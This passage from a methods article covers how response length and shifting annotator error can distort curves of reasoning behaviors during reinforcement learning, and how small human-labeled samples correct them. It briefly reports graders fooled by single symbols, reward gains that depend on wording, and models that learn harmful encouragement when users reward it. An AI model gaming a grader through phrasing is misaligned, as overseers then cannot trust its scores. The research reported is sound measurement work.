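Long examples were not enough to help Llama learn. With either control, its performance after reinforcement learning stayed at about 30–35%, roughly the same as without any preparation, whereas training on solutions with real behaviors had raised it to Qwen's level. Training on empty reasoning also made Qwen stop exploring the behaviors it had shown before.

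Placeholder text lacks the arithmetic and sentences of real reasoning as well as its checks. Ordinary step-by-step solutions of the same length, without checking or backtracking, would have been a stricter control.

The experiment also does not establish whether longer responses contributed to Qwen's rising behavior counts. It shows only that length alone did not produce the higher scores. The published curves show average counts per trace, unadjusted for length. Cutting every trace off at 1,024 tokens limited how far length could inflate the counts, but it did not make short and long traces comparable.

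### Comparing the remedies

Researchers can adjust for length in four main ways, each with its own weakness.

| Remedy | What it measures | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per 1,000 tokens | How densely the behavior occurs in the text | The model becomes wordier or terser |
| Rate per step | How often a step contains the behavior | Steps become longer, or the rule for dividing them fits one checkpoint better |
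| Matching on length | Whether traces of the same length differ | Few early traces are as long as the late ones |
| Regression with length as a covariate | The change between checkpoints at a given length | The assumed relation to length is wrong |

A rate per token is easy to calculate but depends on how wordy the model is. If a model learns to write the same solution and the same two checks in half the tokens, its rate of checking doubles. For search agents, a rate per step is often more natural because each step ends in an action, but a step with 2,000 tokens of reasoning has more room for a check than one with 50.

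Measures based on steps can still be more informative than length. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared ten models and found that longer traces and more reviewing of earlier steps were both associated with lower accuracy. The share of steps in abandoned branches predicted correctness better than either. The number of steps is a suitable denominator for this behavior because only a step can belong to an abandoned branch.

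Matching means pairing early traces with late traces of similar length, ideally on the same problem. After an eightfold increase in length, there may be very few such pairs. The long early traces may be repetitive ones that never finished, and the short late traces may come mostly from easy problems.

Regression uses all the traces. In its simplest form, it fits an equation such as

checks = a + b × training step + c × length

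and treats b as the change that length does not explain. This version assumes that each extra token adds the same number of checks. If early and late traces hardly overlap in length, the estimate depends almost entirely on that assumption. Adding the problem to the regression helps, because hard problems tend to produce both longer responses and more backtracking.

All four remedies are most misleading when the behavior itself makes responses longer. For example, a model might always need 600 tokens to solve a problem and another 150 for each check. It usually checks once early in training and four times later.

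| | Early | Late | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 1 | 4 | 4 times as many |
| Total tokens | 750 | 1,200 | 1.6 times as many |
| Checks per 1,000 tokens | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 times as many |
| Checks per 1,000 tokens of other text | 1.7 | 6.7 | 4 times as many |

The ordinary rate understates the change because every check also adds to the denominator. A rate per step has the same problem if each check is its own step. Matching traces by length hides the change entirely. An early trace of 1,200 tokens must be one of the unusual ones with four checks, so comparing it with a late trace of the same length shows no difference. Controlling for length in a regression also hides the change, because length predicts the number of checks perfectly and adding the training step can't improve the prediction.

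The rate in the last row of the table avoids this by excluding the text of the checks from the denominator. Calculating it requires the annotator to mark where each check begins and ends, so a count or a presence label for the whole trace is not enough. The rate can still be too low if a check finds an error and the model then writes a new solution, because the denominator includes that solution even though the check caused it.

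## Can annotator error create a trend during training?

Longer responses can raise a behavior count because the model checks its work more often per problem. The count can also rise without any change in the model's checking if the annotator makes different mistakes on traces from late in training than on early ones.

### What an imperfect annotator reports

Sensitivity and specificity describe an annotator's errors on a presence label. Sensitivity is the same as recall, and specificity is the share of traces without the behavior that the annotator leaves unlabeled.

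Suppose 200 of 1,000 traces contain verification, so the prevalence is 20%. An annotator with a sensitivity of 0.70 labels 140 of those 200. With a specificity of 0.95, it also wrongly labels 5% of the other 800, which is 40 traces. It therefore reports 180 traces, or 18%. In general:

observed share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

If sensitivity and specificity stay the same throughout training, subtracting this formula at one checkpoint from the same formula at another gives:

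observed change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change

For this annotator, the factor is 0.65. If the true share doubles from 20% to 40%, the reported share rises from 18% to only 31%. The reported curve is too flat, but it moves in the right direction and cannot change unless the true share changes.

The flattening can be severe. In *PROBE* (2026), a language model judged whether tool-using agents had violated written policies. Two people who labeled the same cases agreed almost perfectly and found violations in 20% of them, but the model found violations in 77%. It wrongly flagged 121 of the 207 cases and missed 4 violations, giving it a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 27%. The factor is then 0.17, so a true rise of ten percentage points would look like a rise of less than two.

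### A rise where nothing changed

Now suppose the true share stays at 20% but the annotator's error rates change between two checkpoints:

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Correct labels per 1,000 traces | 140 | 180 |
| False labels per 1,000 traces | 40 | 160 |
| Reported share | 18% | 34% |

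The reported share almost doubles. False labels account for 12 of the 16 extra percentage points, because four in five traces lack the behavior and the annotator can falsely label any of them. For a rare behavior, even a small drop in specificity can therefore produce a large false trend.

An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this. The annotator labels 90% of the early traces correctly and 82% of the late ones, so its accuracy on an equal mixture would be 86%, which looks acceptable.

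Annotator error can create a trend even when the errors average to zero. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) derives the effect for a comparison of two groups. If a language model scores one group too high by δ/2 and the other too low by δ/2, its average error is zero, but the measured difference between the groups is off by δ. For example, if the true rate was 20% both early and late in training, an annotator that reported 12% early and 28% late would be right on average but show a false rise of 16 points.

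A more accurate annotator can bias an estimate more than a less accurate one. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a study in which the true effect of a treatment was 1.0. An annotator with random errors reduced the estimate to about 0.62. Two annotators with higher overall accuracy, but with errors related to the treatment, produced larger biases. In a behavior curve, training corresponds to the treatment.

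A change in annotator error can also hide a real trend. Suppose the true share doubles from 20% to 40% while sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.50 and specificity stays at 0.90. The measured share is 26% at both checkpoints. Something like this could happen when a model stops announcing its checks, as Qwen did on Countdown.

### Why error may change between checkpoints

Reinforcement learning changes the text the annotator reads. Researchers have documented several such changes, but there is much less evidence about how they affect annotators.

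| Change during training | Evidence that it happens | Evidence that it changes annotator error |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent or off-topic responses become rarer | Direct | Inferred |
| Responses get longer | Direct | Some, from comparing traces of different lengths |
| Checks become more or less explicit | Direct | Indirect, from models that grade answers |
| Code replaces prose | Direct | Inferred |

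Zeng and colleagues note that early in training, base models often fail to stop and produce irrelevant or excessively long text. It is unclear how an annotator should label reflection in such text. The prompt that Liu and colleagues wrote for GPT-4o-mini puts incoherent and repetitive responses in a separate category, but it also assigns any response with self-reflection to the self-reflection category. In one response they print, the untrained DeepSeek-V3-Base writes "awkward silence" in the middle of a solution, followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking." If GPT-4o-mini treats such responses as incoherent, it will miss some early reflection, and the reflection count will rise as the model learns to write coherently.

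Code could have the opposite effect. A line of code that substitutes an answer into an equation and stops if the result is wrong is an enacted check, but an annotator whose examples are all in prose might label it as ordinary calculation. If a model moves its checks into code during training, the annotator's sensitivity would fall and the curve would be too low at the end of training.

The evidence about wording comes from models that grade answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of that research, cites an experiment in which single symbols or generic openings to a chain of reasoning raised the average rate of wrongly accepted answers to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. In another experiment, researchers trained a model using rewards from a grader that scores reasoning steps. When they rephrased the model's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so that part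 of the gain depended on wording.

The pressure on an annotator is weaker because its labels usually do not affect the reward, so training does not reward the model for phrases that the annotator mislabels. But training on correct answers can still change the model's phrasing as a side effect. The risk is much greater when the labels are part of the reward, as when Jin and colleagues rewarded search behaviors.

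*TinyV* (2025) comes closer to measuring error over time. It compared a rule-based answer checker with a language model's judgments at each step of reinforcement learning. The checker wrongly rejected some correct answers, and although the checker itself did not change, these errors distorted the training signal most in the early stages. But the study checked answers rather than behaviors, and its reference labels came from a language model.

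### Do annotators do worse on long traces?

Response length is the most worrying of these changes because it can grow so much. Liu and colleagues remark that GPT-4o-mini struggles with long and complex responses. That is a reason to test for the problem, but they give no error rates, and their example, the one about 496 and 492, is only a few sentences long.

Agent traces provide better evidence. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four experts marked 841 errors in 148 traces of agents answering research questions or fixing software. They recorded each error's category and the "span" (a single model call or tool call) where it occurred. Language models then read whole traces and tried to find the same errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the category and the location right only 18% of the time on research traces and 5% on software traces.

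In *TRAIL*, accuracy fell as traces got longer. Input length had a correlation of −0.38 with accuracy in locating errors, and about −0.29 with accuracy in getting both the location and the category right. These correlations are moderate, and longer traces may also be harder in other ways. The traces averaged about 290,000 tokens for research and 620,000 for software. A mathematics response that grows from 600 tokens to 5,000 during training is still far shorter, so these results don't show how much an annotator's accuracy would change over such a run.

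Difficulty may matter separately from length. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), six of seven models made more errors on items they rated as harder to label. The correlations were weak (0.18 to 0.31), partly because the models rated almost every item as easy.

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, argue that much of the trouble comes from asking one judge to do everything. They used six judges and had each check one aspect, such as whether the agent followed its plan or called its tools properly. They used only the research traces, developing the prompts on half of them and testing the judges on the other half, which contained 281 errors.

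| Judge | Errors detected | Errors located |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIL's judge, without a description of the agent | 54% | 31% |
| TRAIL's judge, with a description of the agent | 55% | 49% |
| Six specialized judges together | 95% | 86% |

This is a large improvement, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from dividing the task. The specialized judges also had new prompts with worked examples, and using six judges gave each error several chances to be found.

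The more important limitation for behavior curves is that the 86% covers only errors that people had marked. It corresponds to sensitivity and leaves out false alarms, which were common for some of the judges. When the plan-quality judge flagged a problem, it was right only 37% of the time, compared with 88% for the tool-call judge. An annotator like the plan-quality judge could find most cases of a behavior and still produce a misleading curve.

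In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) divided the traces, not only the task. They had GPT-5.4 judge each span separately and added some judgments about the agent's overall behavior. On research traces, 82% of the spans it flagged matched an error that people had marked, compared with 29% when the same model read each trace in one go. On the much longer software traces, the figures were 86% and 7%. They do not directly compare their results with those of Jia and colleagues, who tested on only half of the research traces and left out some of the standard *TRAIL* measures.

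The stability of these results across trace lengths matters at least as much as the level of accuracy. If an annotator is equally accurate on short and long traces, longer traces alone can't create a trend. Researchers who label reasoning could try the same approach by dividing traces into passages of similar length, though each passage would still need some of the preceding text as context.

Some apparent errors in these studies may be mistakes in the human labels. Madvil and colleagues found a trace in which an agent repeatedly called a tool with invalid arguments. The human annotators placed the error in the tool call at two steps, but at the next two they placed it in the model call that produced the tool call. A language model applying a consistent rule could not match both choices.

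### From wrong labels to wrong conclusions

Researchers outside machine learning have studied the consequences of such errors more thoroughly. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examined how often a language model's labels lead social scientists to a different conclusion from the one human labels support. The paper uses "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion, deliberately or by accident, through the choice of model, prompt or settings.

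They collected 37 labeling tasks from 21 datasets that had human or otherwise reliable labels. Eighteen language models labeled the same texts with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether the manifestos of Britain's Conservative Party contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour's. They ran every test once with the reference labels and again with each set of model labels, and compared the conclusions.

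| Result | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where the reference labels showed none | 26% | 26% |
| Missed a difference that the reference labels showed | 32% | 59% |
| Found a significant difference in the wrong direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to cases with and without a true difference. GPT-4o is far more capable than the tiny Llama model, and its labels missed far fewer real differences but produced false ones just as often. The false differences are more troubling for anyone who plots behavior curves, because comparing an early checkpoint with a late one also means comparing two groups of texts.

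High accuracy reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but didn't eliminate it. On one task, some labels with an F1 score of 96% still led to the wrong conclusion in 16% of tests, and on another, the risk was 50% at an F1 score of 93%. For several models and tasks, the labels did more harm than labels with random errors would have at the same F1 score, which suggests that the errors differed systematically between groups. Conclusions were least reliable when the difference was close to the threshold for statistical significance, so a small change between checkpoints deserves the most suspicion.

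For 94% of the hypotheses with no true difference, a researcher who wanted a statistically significant difference could get one from at least one combination of model and prompt. When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, the figure was still about 70%. They recommend that researchers choose their settings before seeing the results and report every combination they tried.

The percentages don't apply directly to behavior curves. Baumann and colleagues count a result as wrong if it falls on the other side of the significance threshold, even when the two estimates are almost the same. Many of their texts are as short as tweets. But they removed texts that several people had labeled differently, so real data may be harder to label. Two political parties may also differ less in how they write than a model does before and after training.

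*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to an analysis in advance and running it with the next language model to be released. This makes it hard to try annotators until one gives the desired result. However, an honestly chosen annotator could still produce more false positives on traces from late in training.

### Testing the annotator at each checkpoint

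No published study appears to report an annotator's sensitivity and specificity for reasoning behaviors separately at each training checkpoint. Researchers know the risk exists. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), for example, acknowledges that its reference judges may share biases that matter as the trained model's outputs change. But it is unknown how much annotator error affects published behavior curves.

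Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) come close to testing this in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 models in simulated conversations where some users reward harmful encouragement, and had GPT-4.1-mini score how harmful the responses were at each step. The three researchers also rated 150 responses without knowing the model, the training step or GPT-4.1-mini's score. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.79 versus 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa).

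In two of the three settings, however, GPT-4.1-mini rated responses as less harmful than the researchers did. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that its scores can be used to track changes during training but not to judge absolute levels. The scores track changes reliably only if GPT-4.1-mini understates harm equally at every training step, and an agreement figure calculated over all steps together can't establish this.

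**Human labels from every checkpoint** would directly test whether annotator error creates the trend. In the worked example, 100 human-labeled traces from each checkpoint would include about 80 without the behavior. The annotator would mislabel about 4 of these early in training and 16 late, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. But only about 20 traces would have the behavior, and if the annotator detected 14 of them early and 18 late, the difference could easily be chance. A sample this size can therefore reveal a large drop in specificity but miss a substantial change in sensitivity. If labeling every checkpoint costs too much, the first, middle and last are the obvious choices.

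Linguists who study how language changes face a similar problem, because their texts also change over time. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) used a language model to classify uses of the verb "consider" and broke down the errors by decade. On one task, the model made 14 errors in 1,454 cases, spread over ten decades. That is too few errors to compare decades precisely, but errors this rare could hardly create a large trend.

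The human labels may also be less reliable at some checkpoints. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two people gave the same score to 56% of 100 responses from six models, but to only 18% of the 11 responses from GPT-4o. The GPT-4o sample is tiny, but the difference is a reason to have two people label some traces from each checkpoint.

**Blinding and shuffling** help prevent human labelers from introducing a false trend. A person who knows that a trace comes from the end of training may expect to find more verification in it. People also become stricter or more lenient as they work, so if they labeled the checkpoints in order, that drift would look like a change in the model. Researchers should mix the checkpoints in random order and remove step numbers, scores and file names. They should also hide the annotator's labels. *Does the Agent's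 Map Match the Territory?* (2026) warns that these can sway a reviewer. Blinding is never complete, since people can often guess the stage of training from a trace's length and style.

**A second annotator**, preferably a model from another family, is cheap enough to run on every trace. If its curve rises during training while the first annotator's stays flat, the error rates of at least one of them are changing. Human annotators can then focus on the checkpoints where the two disagree most. Agreement is less informative because both may make the same mistake. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a study in which language models agreed more with each other than with a human reviewer.

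**Planted examples** have labels that researchers know in advance. For instance, researchers can take traces without verification from each checkpoint, insert a check written in that checkpoint's style, and measure how often the annotator finds it. This estimates the annotator's sensitivity even when natural cases are rare.

Planting traces without the behavior is harder, because artificial traces can be too easy to recognize. *Checking the Checkers* describes a grader that accepted only 2% of deliberately corrupted answers, a rate that may not hold for the mistakes models make naturally. The grader also rejected 39% of correct answers, so a test that used only corrupted answers would have greatly overstated its accuracy.

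Natural examples with known labels avoid this problem. The proposal to preregister for the next language model uses peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available, so any review that a language model labels as AI-written is almost certainly a false positive. Reasoning traces can provide similar examples if the codebook counts verification only after the model has reached an answer. Researchers can then cut traces from each checkpoint just before the first answer, so that every verification label on the remaining text is a false positive. If the false positive rate rises from one checkpoint to the next, specificity on this kind of text is falling.

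## How can a small set of human labels correct the curves?

Researchers can use human labels from each checkpoint to detect changes in the annotator's error rates and to estimate the behavior curve they would have gotten if people had labeled every trace. Epidemiologists have long made such corrections for imperfect medical tests, and statisticians have recently adapted the methods to labels from language models.

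### Solving for the true share

The formula in the previous section gives the share an annotator reports for a given prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. Solving it for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the previous section's example, the reported share rose from 18% to 34% although the true share stayed at 20%. The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true share at both checkpoints:

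- Early: (0.18 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.65 = 20%
- Late: (0.34 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.70 = 20%

Measuring error rates at one checkpoint and using them for all would save human labels, but here it makes the false trend worse:

| Error rates used | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 18% | 34% |
| Each checkpoint's own | 20% | 20% |
| Early rates for both | 20% | 45% |
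| Late rates for both | −3% | 20% |
| Average of the two for both | 8% | 32% |

With the same sensitivity and specificity throughout, the formula divides the observed change by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This divisor is below 1 for any imperfect annotator, so the division enlarges a false change as well as a real one.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening with real data. Language models judged the answers of two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The raw judgments of one judge, Mistral Large, made Gemma look 12.7 points less accurate, and correcting them with shared error rates widened this apparent deficit to 33 points. The 95% confidence interval lay entirely below zero, so the result looked conclusive.

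Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Mistral Large's labels barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and no formula can correct for that.

In mathematics, the judges' quality did not differ significantly between the two models, but using shared error rates still produced a false difference. Failing to detect a change in error rates is therefore a poor reason to assume they are constant.

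Impossible values like the −3% in the table are a useful warning that the error rates don't fit the data. They can also result from too few human labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one estimate of specificity was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates that used it were negative.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a less extreme example from medicine. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from estimating the test's specificity on only 32 people without HIV. Researchers measuring a rare behavior likewise need many human-labeled traces that lack it.

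The error rates must also be measured in the same unit as the curve. *Catching One in Five* (2026) measured how many kinds of defect a judge could find, but the correction needed the share of defective conversation turns the judge would flag, so the paper's corrected figures are only rough illustrations.

### Adding the average error back

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a more direct approach that doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The annotator labels a large set of traces, and people also label a small random sample from the same checkpoint. The estimate is:

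prevalence = average model label + average of (human label − model label)

The first average covers the N traces with only model labels, and the second covers the n traces with both model and human labels. A label is 1 if the behavior is present and 0 if it is absent.

Suppose the annotator labels 34% of 5,000 traces from the late checkpoint as containing verification. In a random sample of 200 other traces from that checkpoint, people find verification in 40 and the annotator finds it in 68. The average difference is (40 − 68) / 200, or −14 percentage points, so the corrected share is 20%. At the early checkpoint, people would typically find verification in 40 of 200 sampled traces and the annotator in 36. The correction is then +2 points, which raises the annotator's estimate from 18% to 20%.

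This estimate is right on average, no matter how inaccurate the annotator is, if the human-labeled traces are a random sample and researchers chose the annotator's prompt without using those traces' labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses the second condition, which means researchers can't reuse the labels they tuned the prompt on. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

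### How many human labels does the annotator save?

The precision of the estimate depends on its variance:

variance = (variance of model labels) / N + (variance of human − model differences) / n

The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. Because N is large, most of the uncertainty comes from the human-labeled sample.

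Suppose 5,000 traces have only model labels, 200 have both model and human labels, and the true share of traces with the behavior is 20%. An estimate from the 200 human labels alone would have a variance of 0.20 × 0.80 / 200 = 0.0008 and a standard error of 0.028.

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, the annotator marks the behavior in 34% of traces, so the variance of its labels is 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.2244. It falsely marks the behavior in 16% of all traces and misses it in another 2%, so the average squared difference between its labels and the correct ones is 0.18. Subtracting the square of the average difference, 0.14² = 0.0196, gives the variance of the difference, 0.1604.

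variance = 0.2244 / 5,000 + 0.1604 / 200 = 0.00085

The standard error is 0.029, slightly larger than with the human labels alone. The 5,000 model labels don't improve the estimate, because the annotator's errors vary as much from trace to trace as the behavior does.

**Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.97.** The annotator reports 21.4%, and it is wrong on only 3.4% of traces. The two variances are 0.1682 and 0.0338.

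variance = 0.1682 / 5,000 + 0.0338 / 200 = 0.00020

The standard error is now 0.014. Reaching it with human labels alone would take about 790 of them, so this annotator saves nearly 600.

### Giving a poor annotator less weight

A sensible method would rely less on a poor annotator. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight, λ, that does this:

prevalence = average human label + λ × (average model label over the N traces − average model label in the human-labeled sample)

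The estimate uses only the human labels when λ = 0 and is ordinary prediction-powered inference when λ = 1. Researchers estimate the best λ from the human-labeled sample, and it is higher when the model's labels track the human ones closely. In large samples, the tuned estimate is at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone.

The best λ is about 0.48 for the weaker annotator above and 0.84 for the stronger one. The table compares the methods, using variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

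| Standard error with 200 human labels | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.80 | Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.040 | 0.015 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Tuned version | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| Human labels needed alone to match the tuned version | about 300 | about 890 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that ordinary prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, unless the annotator is perfect. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They used people's votes on 10% of the comparisons to correct two language models' judgments on the rest. The 90% intervals for a win rate were 0.76–0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, which makes them nearly useless, and 0.27–0.30 wide with the tuned version of prediction-powered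 inference.

However, each sample contained only about 41 to 49 human votes, and applying the usual formula to those votes alone gives intervals about 0.23–0.26 wide. The judges seem to have been too weak to add any precision.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They point out that it still works when the behavior's frequency differs between the human-labeled sample and the data to be corrected, as long as the annotator's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference is biased in that situation.

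This advantage matters if researchers want to reuse old human labels, but a change in the model's writing can also change the error rates. If people label a random sample from every checkpoint, the sample has the same prevalence as the full data on average, and the tuned version is the better choice.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues also work out when Rogan–Gladen beats using the human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%, or about 89% for a behavior that appears in 20% of traces. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough.

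### Correcting a regression

A regression that adjusts for response length is also affected by the annotator's errors. If the annotator assigns more false labels to long traces, the regression will overestimate the effect of length and misestimate the effect of training.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for this problem. It has four steps:

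1. People label a random sample of traces, each selected with a known probability.
2. A statistical model learns to predict the human label from the annotator's label and features such as length. It makes each prediction without having trained on that trace.
3. Every trace receives a corrected label, which is the prediction plus, for human-labeled traces only, (human label − prediction) / selection probability.
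4. The researchers run the regression on the corrected labels.

For example, suppose people label 4% of the traces, and the prediction for one of those traces is 0.3. If the human label is 1, the corrected label is 0.3 + 0.7 / 0.04 = 17.8. If it is 0, the corrected label is 0.3 − 0.3 / 0.04 = −7.2. These numbers make no sense as labels for a single trace, but each human-labeled trace represents 25 traces, and the errors cancel out on average.

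The method applies when the behavior is the outcome of the regression. The original method doesn't cover regressions that use the label as a predictor, such as one that tests whether verification predicts a correct answer.

*LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) applied the method to reasoning traces. People had already judged whether each of 594,690 steps in mathematics solutions was sound, and GPT-5-mini judged the same steps. GPT-5-mini was too strict, especially on some kinds of step and toward the end of a trace. For example, it rated verification steps as sound 11.9 percentage points less often than people did. A model that learned to write longer solutions with more checks could therefore appear to reason worse.

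With 200 human labels, design-based supervised learning estimated the regression coefficients with about a seventh of the error from using those labels alone. The advantage disappeared above roughly 1,000 labels. Some of the gain at 200 labels is probably because a regression with ten coefficients performs badly on so few labels, only about 17 of which would be for unsound steps.

Another correction is to add a short summary of the judge's bias to its prompt. With GPT-5-mini, this reduced the gap between the judge's overall rate and the human rate from 7.8 to 0.9 points on new steps. But the feedback mainly made the judge more lenient, not better at telling sound steps from unsound ones. It can also make an accurate judge worse, so researchers still need human labels to check the result.

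### Choosing the traces

To correct a behavior curve, researchers should draw a separate random sample of traces from every checkpoint they want to correct, and record each trace's probability of selection. Without those probabilities, they can't generalize from the sample. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), people labeled 31 runs of AI agents, chosen mainly because they were difficult. Two language models each matched the human label in 19 of the 25 clear cases. *BAITBENCH* rightly says that this agreement rate is not an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

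When a behavior is rare, there is reason to sample some items with higher probability than others. *The As-If Machine* (2026) added likely cases to its human-labeled sample because the annotator had assigned a label to only 10.3% of survey responses. Another option is to sample flagged and unflagged items separately, as *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) did. People checked 600 posts that a model had flagged as revealing something about an agent's owner and confirmed 463 of them. They also checked 361 unflagged posts for missed cases.

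Such samples need weights. Suppose an annotator flags 500 of 5,000 traces, and people label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones.

| | Traces | Behavior found by people | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 77 of 100 | 385 |
| Unflagged | 4,500 | 3 of 100 | 135 |
| Total | 5,000 | | 520 (10.4%) |

Without weights, the prevalence would appear to be 40% (80 of 200). The annotator's sensitivity would appear to be 96% (77 of 80), but the weighted estimate is 74% (385 of 520).

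Oversampling flagged traces also does little to reduce the standard error. Each unflagged trace in the sample represents 45 traces, so the three missed cases cause most of the uncertainty. An equal split gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, while a random sample of 200 with the tuned correction gives 1.5. The best split, about 43 flagged and 157 unflagged traces, gives 1.4. Researchers could look for missed cases more efficiently by sampling more of the unflagged traces that a keyword list or second annotator picks out, again with known sampling probabilities.

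### Several steps from one trace

Labeling ten steps from one trace is quicker than labeling one step from each of ten, but it provides less information, because steps in the same trace tend to resemble each other. A common approximation is:

effective number of labels = number of labels / (1 + (labels per trace − 1) × correlation within a trace)

Zhao and colleagues checked their annotator on 56 steps from eight traces, or seven per trace. If the correlation between steps in the same trace were 0.3, those 56 steps would provide about as much information as 20 independent ones.

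Ignoring the similarity among items in the same cluster makes confidence intervals much too narrow. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) studied how often Japan's prime minister appeared in frames from television news, where frames from one broadcast are very similar. The ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 25–54% of the time. Intervals that treated each broadcast as a cluster contained it 93–95% of the time in all but one setting. When people labeled only 5% of the frames, concentrating the labels in whole broadcasts nearly doubled the error compared with spreading them across broadcasts.

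Traces of the same problem are also related, so clustering by problem is usually safest. When Murugaboopathy and colleagues clustered steps by problem, their standard errors became 3 to 3.5 times larger.

The formulas that Broska and Howes derive assume that a trace's chance of being selected for human labeling doesn't depend on the annotator's labels. Researchers who oversample flagged traces need a different method, such as a weighted bootstrap.

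### An interval for the change

The question about a behavior curve is usually whether two checkpoints differ, so researchers should report an interval for the difference. A bootstrap can provide one:

1. Draw problems at random with replacement, keeping all the traces for each problem from both checkpoints together.
2. Recalculate the correction and the corrected share at each checkpoint, using the sampling weights.
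3. Record the difference, and repeat several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The correction needs to be recalculated each time because the human-labeled sample is itself a source of uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a Rogan–Gladen correction by resampling both the 82 papers in the study and the annotator's error rates. *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian tendencies in language models, also includes this uncertainty and reports corrected rates by default.

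The table shows roughly how many human labels each checkpoint needs for the tuned correction. It assumes that the behavior appears in about 20% of traces, that each checkpoint has 5,000 model labels, and that the traces are independent.

| 95% interval for the difference | Human labels alone | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.80 | Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 percentage points | 490 | 330 | 105 |
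| ±3 percentage points | 1,370 | 970 | 340 |

With 200 human labels per checkpoint, the interval would be about ±6 points for the weaker annotator and ±4 for the stronger one. Either annotator could detect a rise from 20% to 40%, but the weaker one would often miss a rise from 20% to 25%.

Researchers who don't know the annotator's error rates in advance may prefer to add human labels until the confidence interval is narrow enough. Ordinary intervals become unreliable when researchers check them repeatedly and use the results to decide when to stop. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) provides intervals that remain valid under this practice. When estimating the share of news headlines that contained misinformation, its method needed 616 human labels for an interval 0.10 wide, compared with 742 for the best alternative.

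### What the correction leaves in place

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If people catch 90% of the traces that contain a behavior and wrongly flag 5% of those that don't, they will label 22% of traces as containing it when the true share is 20%, and the corrected curve will show 22% too. If their error rates change during training, the correction will add a false trend. Egami and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to such errors, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements.

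The corrected curve also inherits the codebook's definitions. If they count stated checks as verification, even a perfect correction will count them too.

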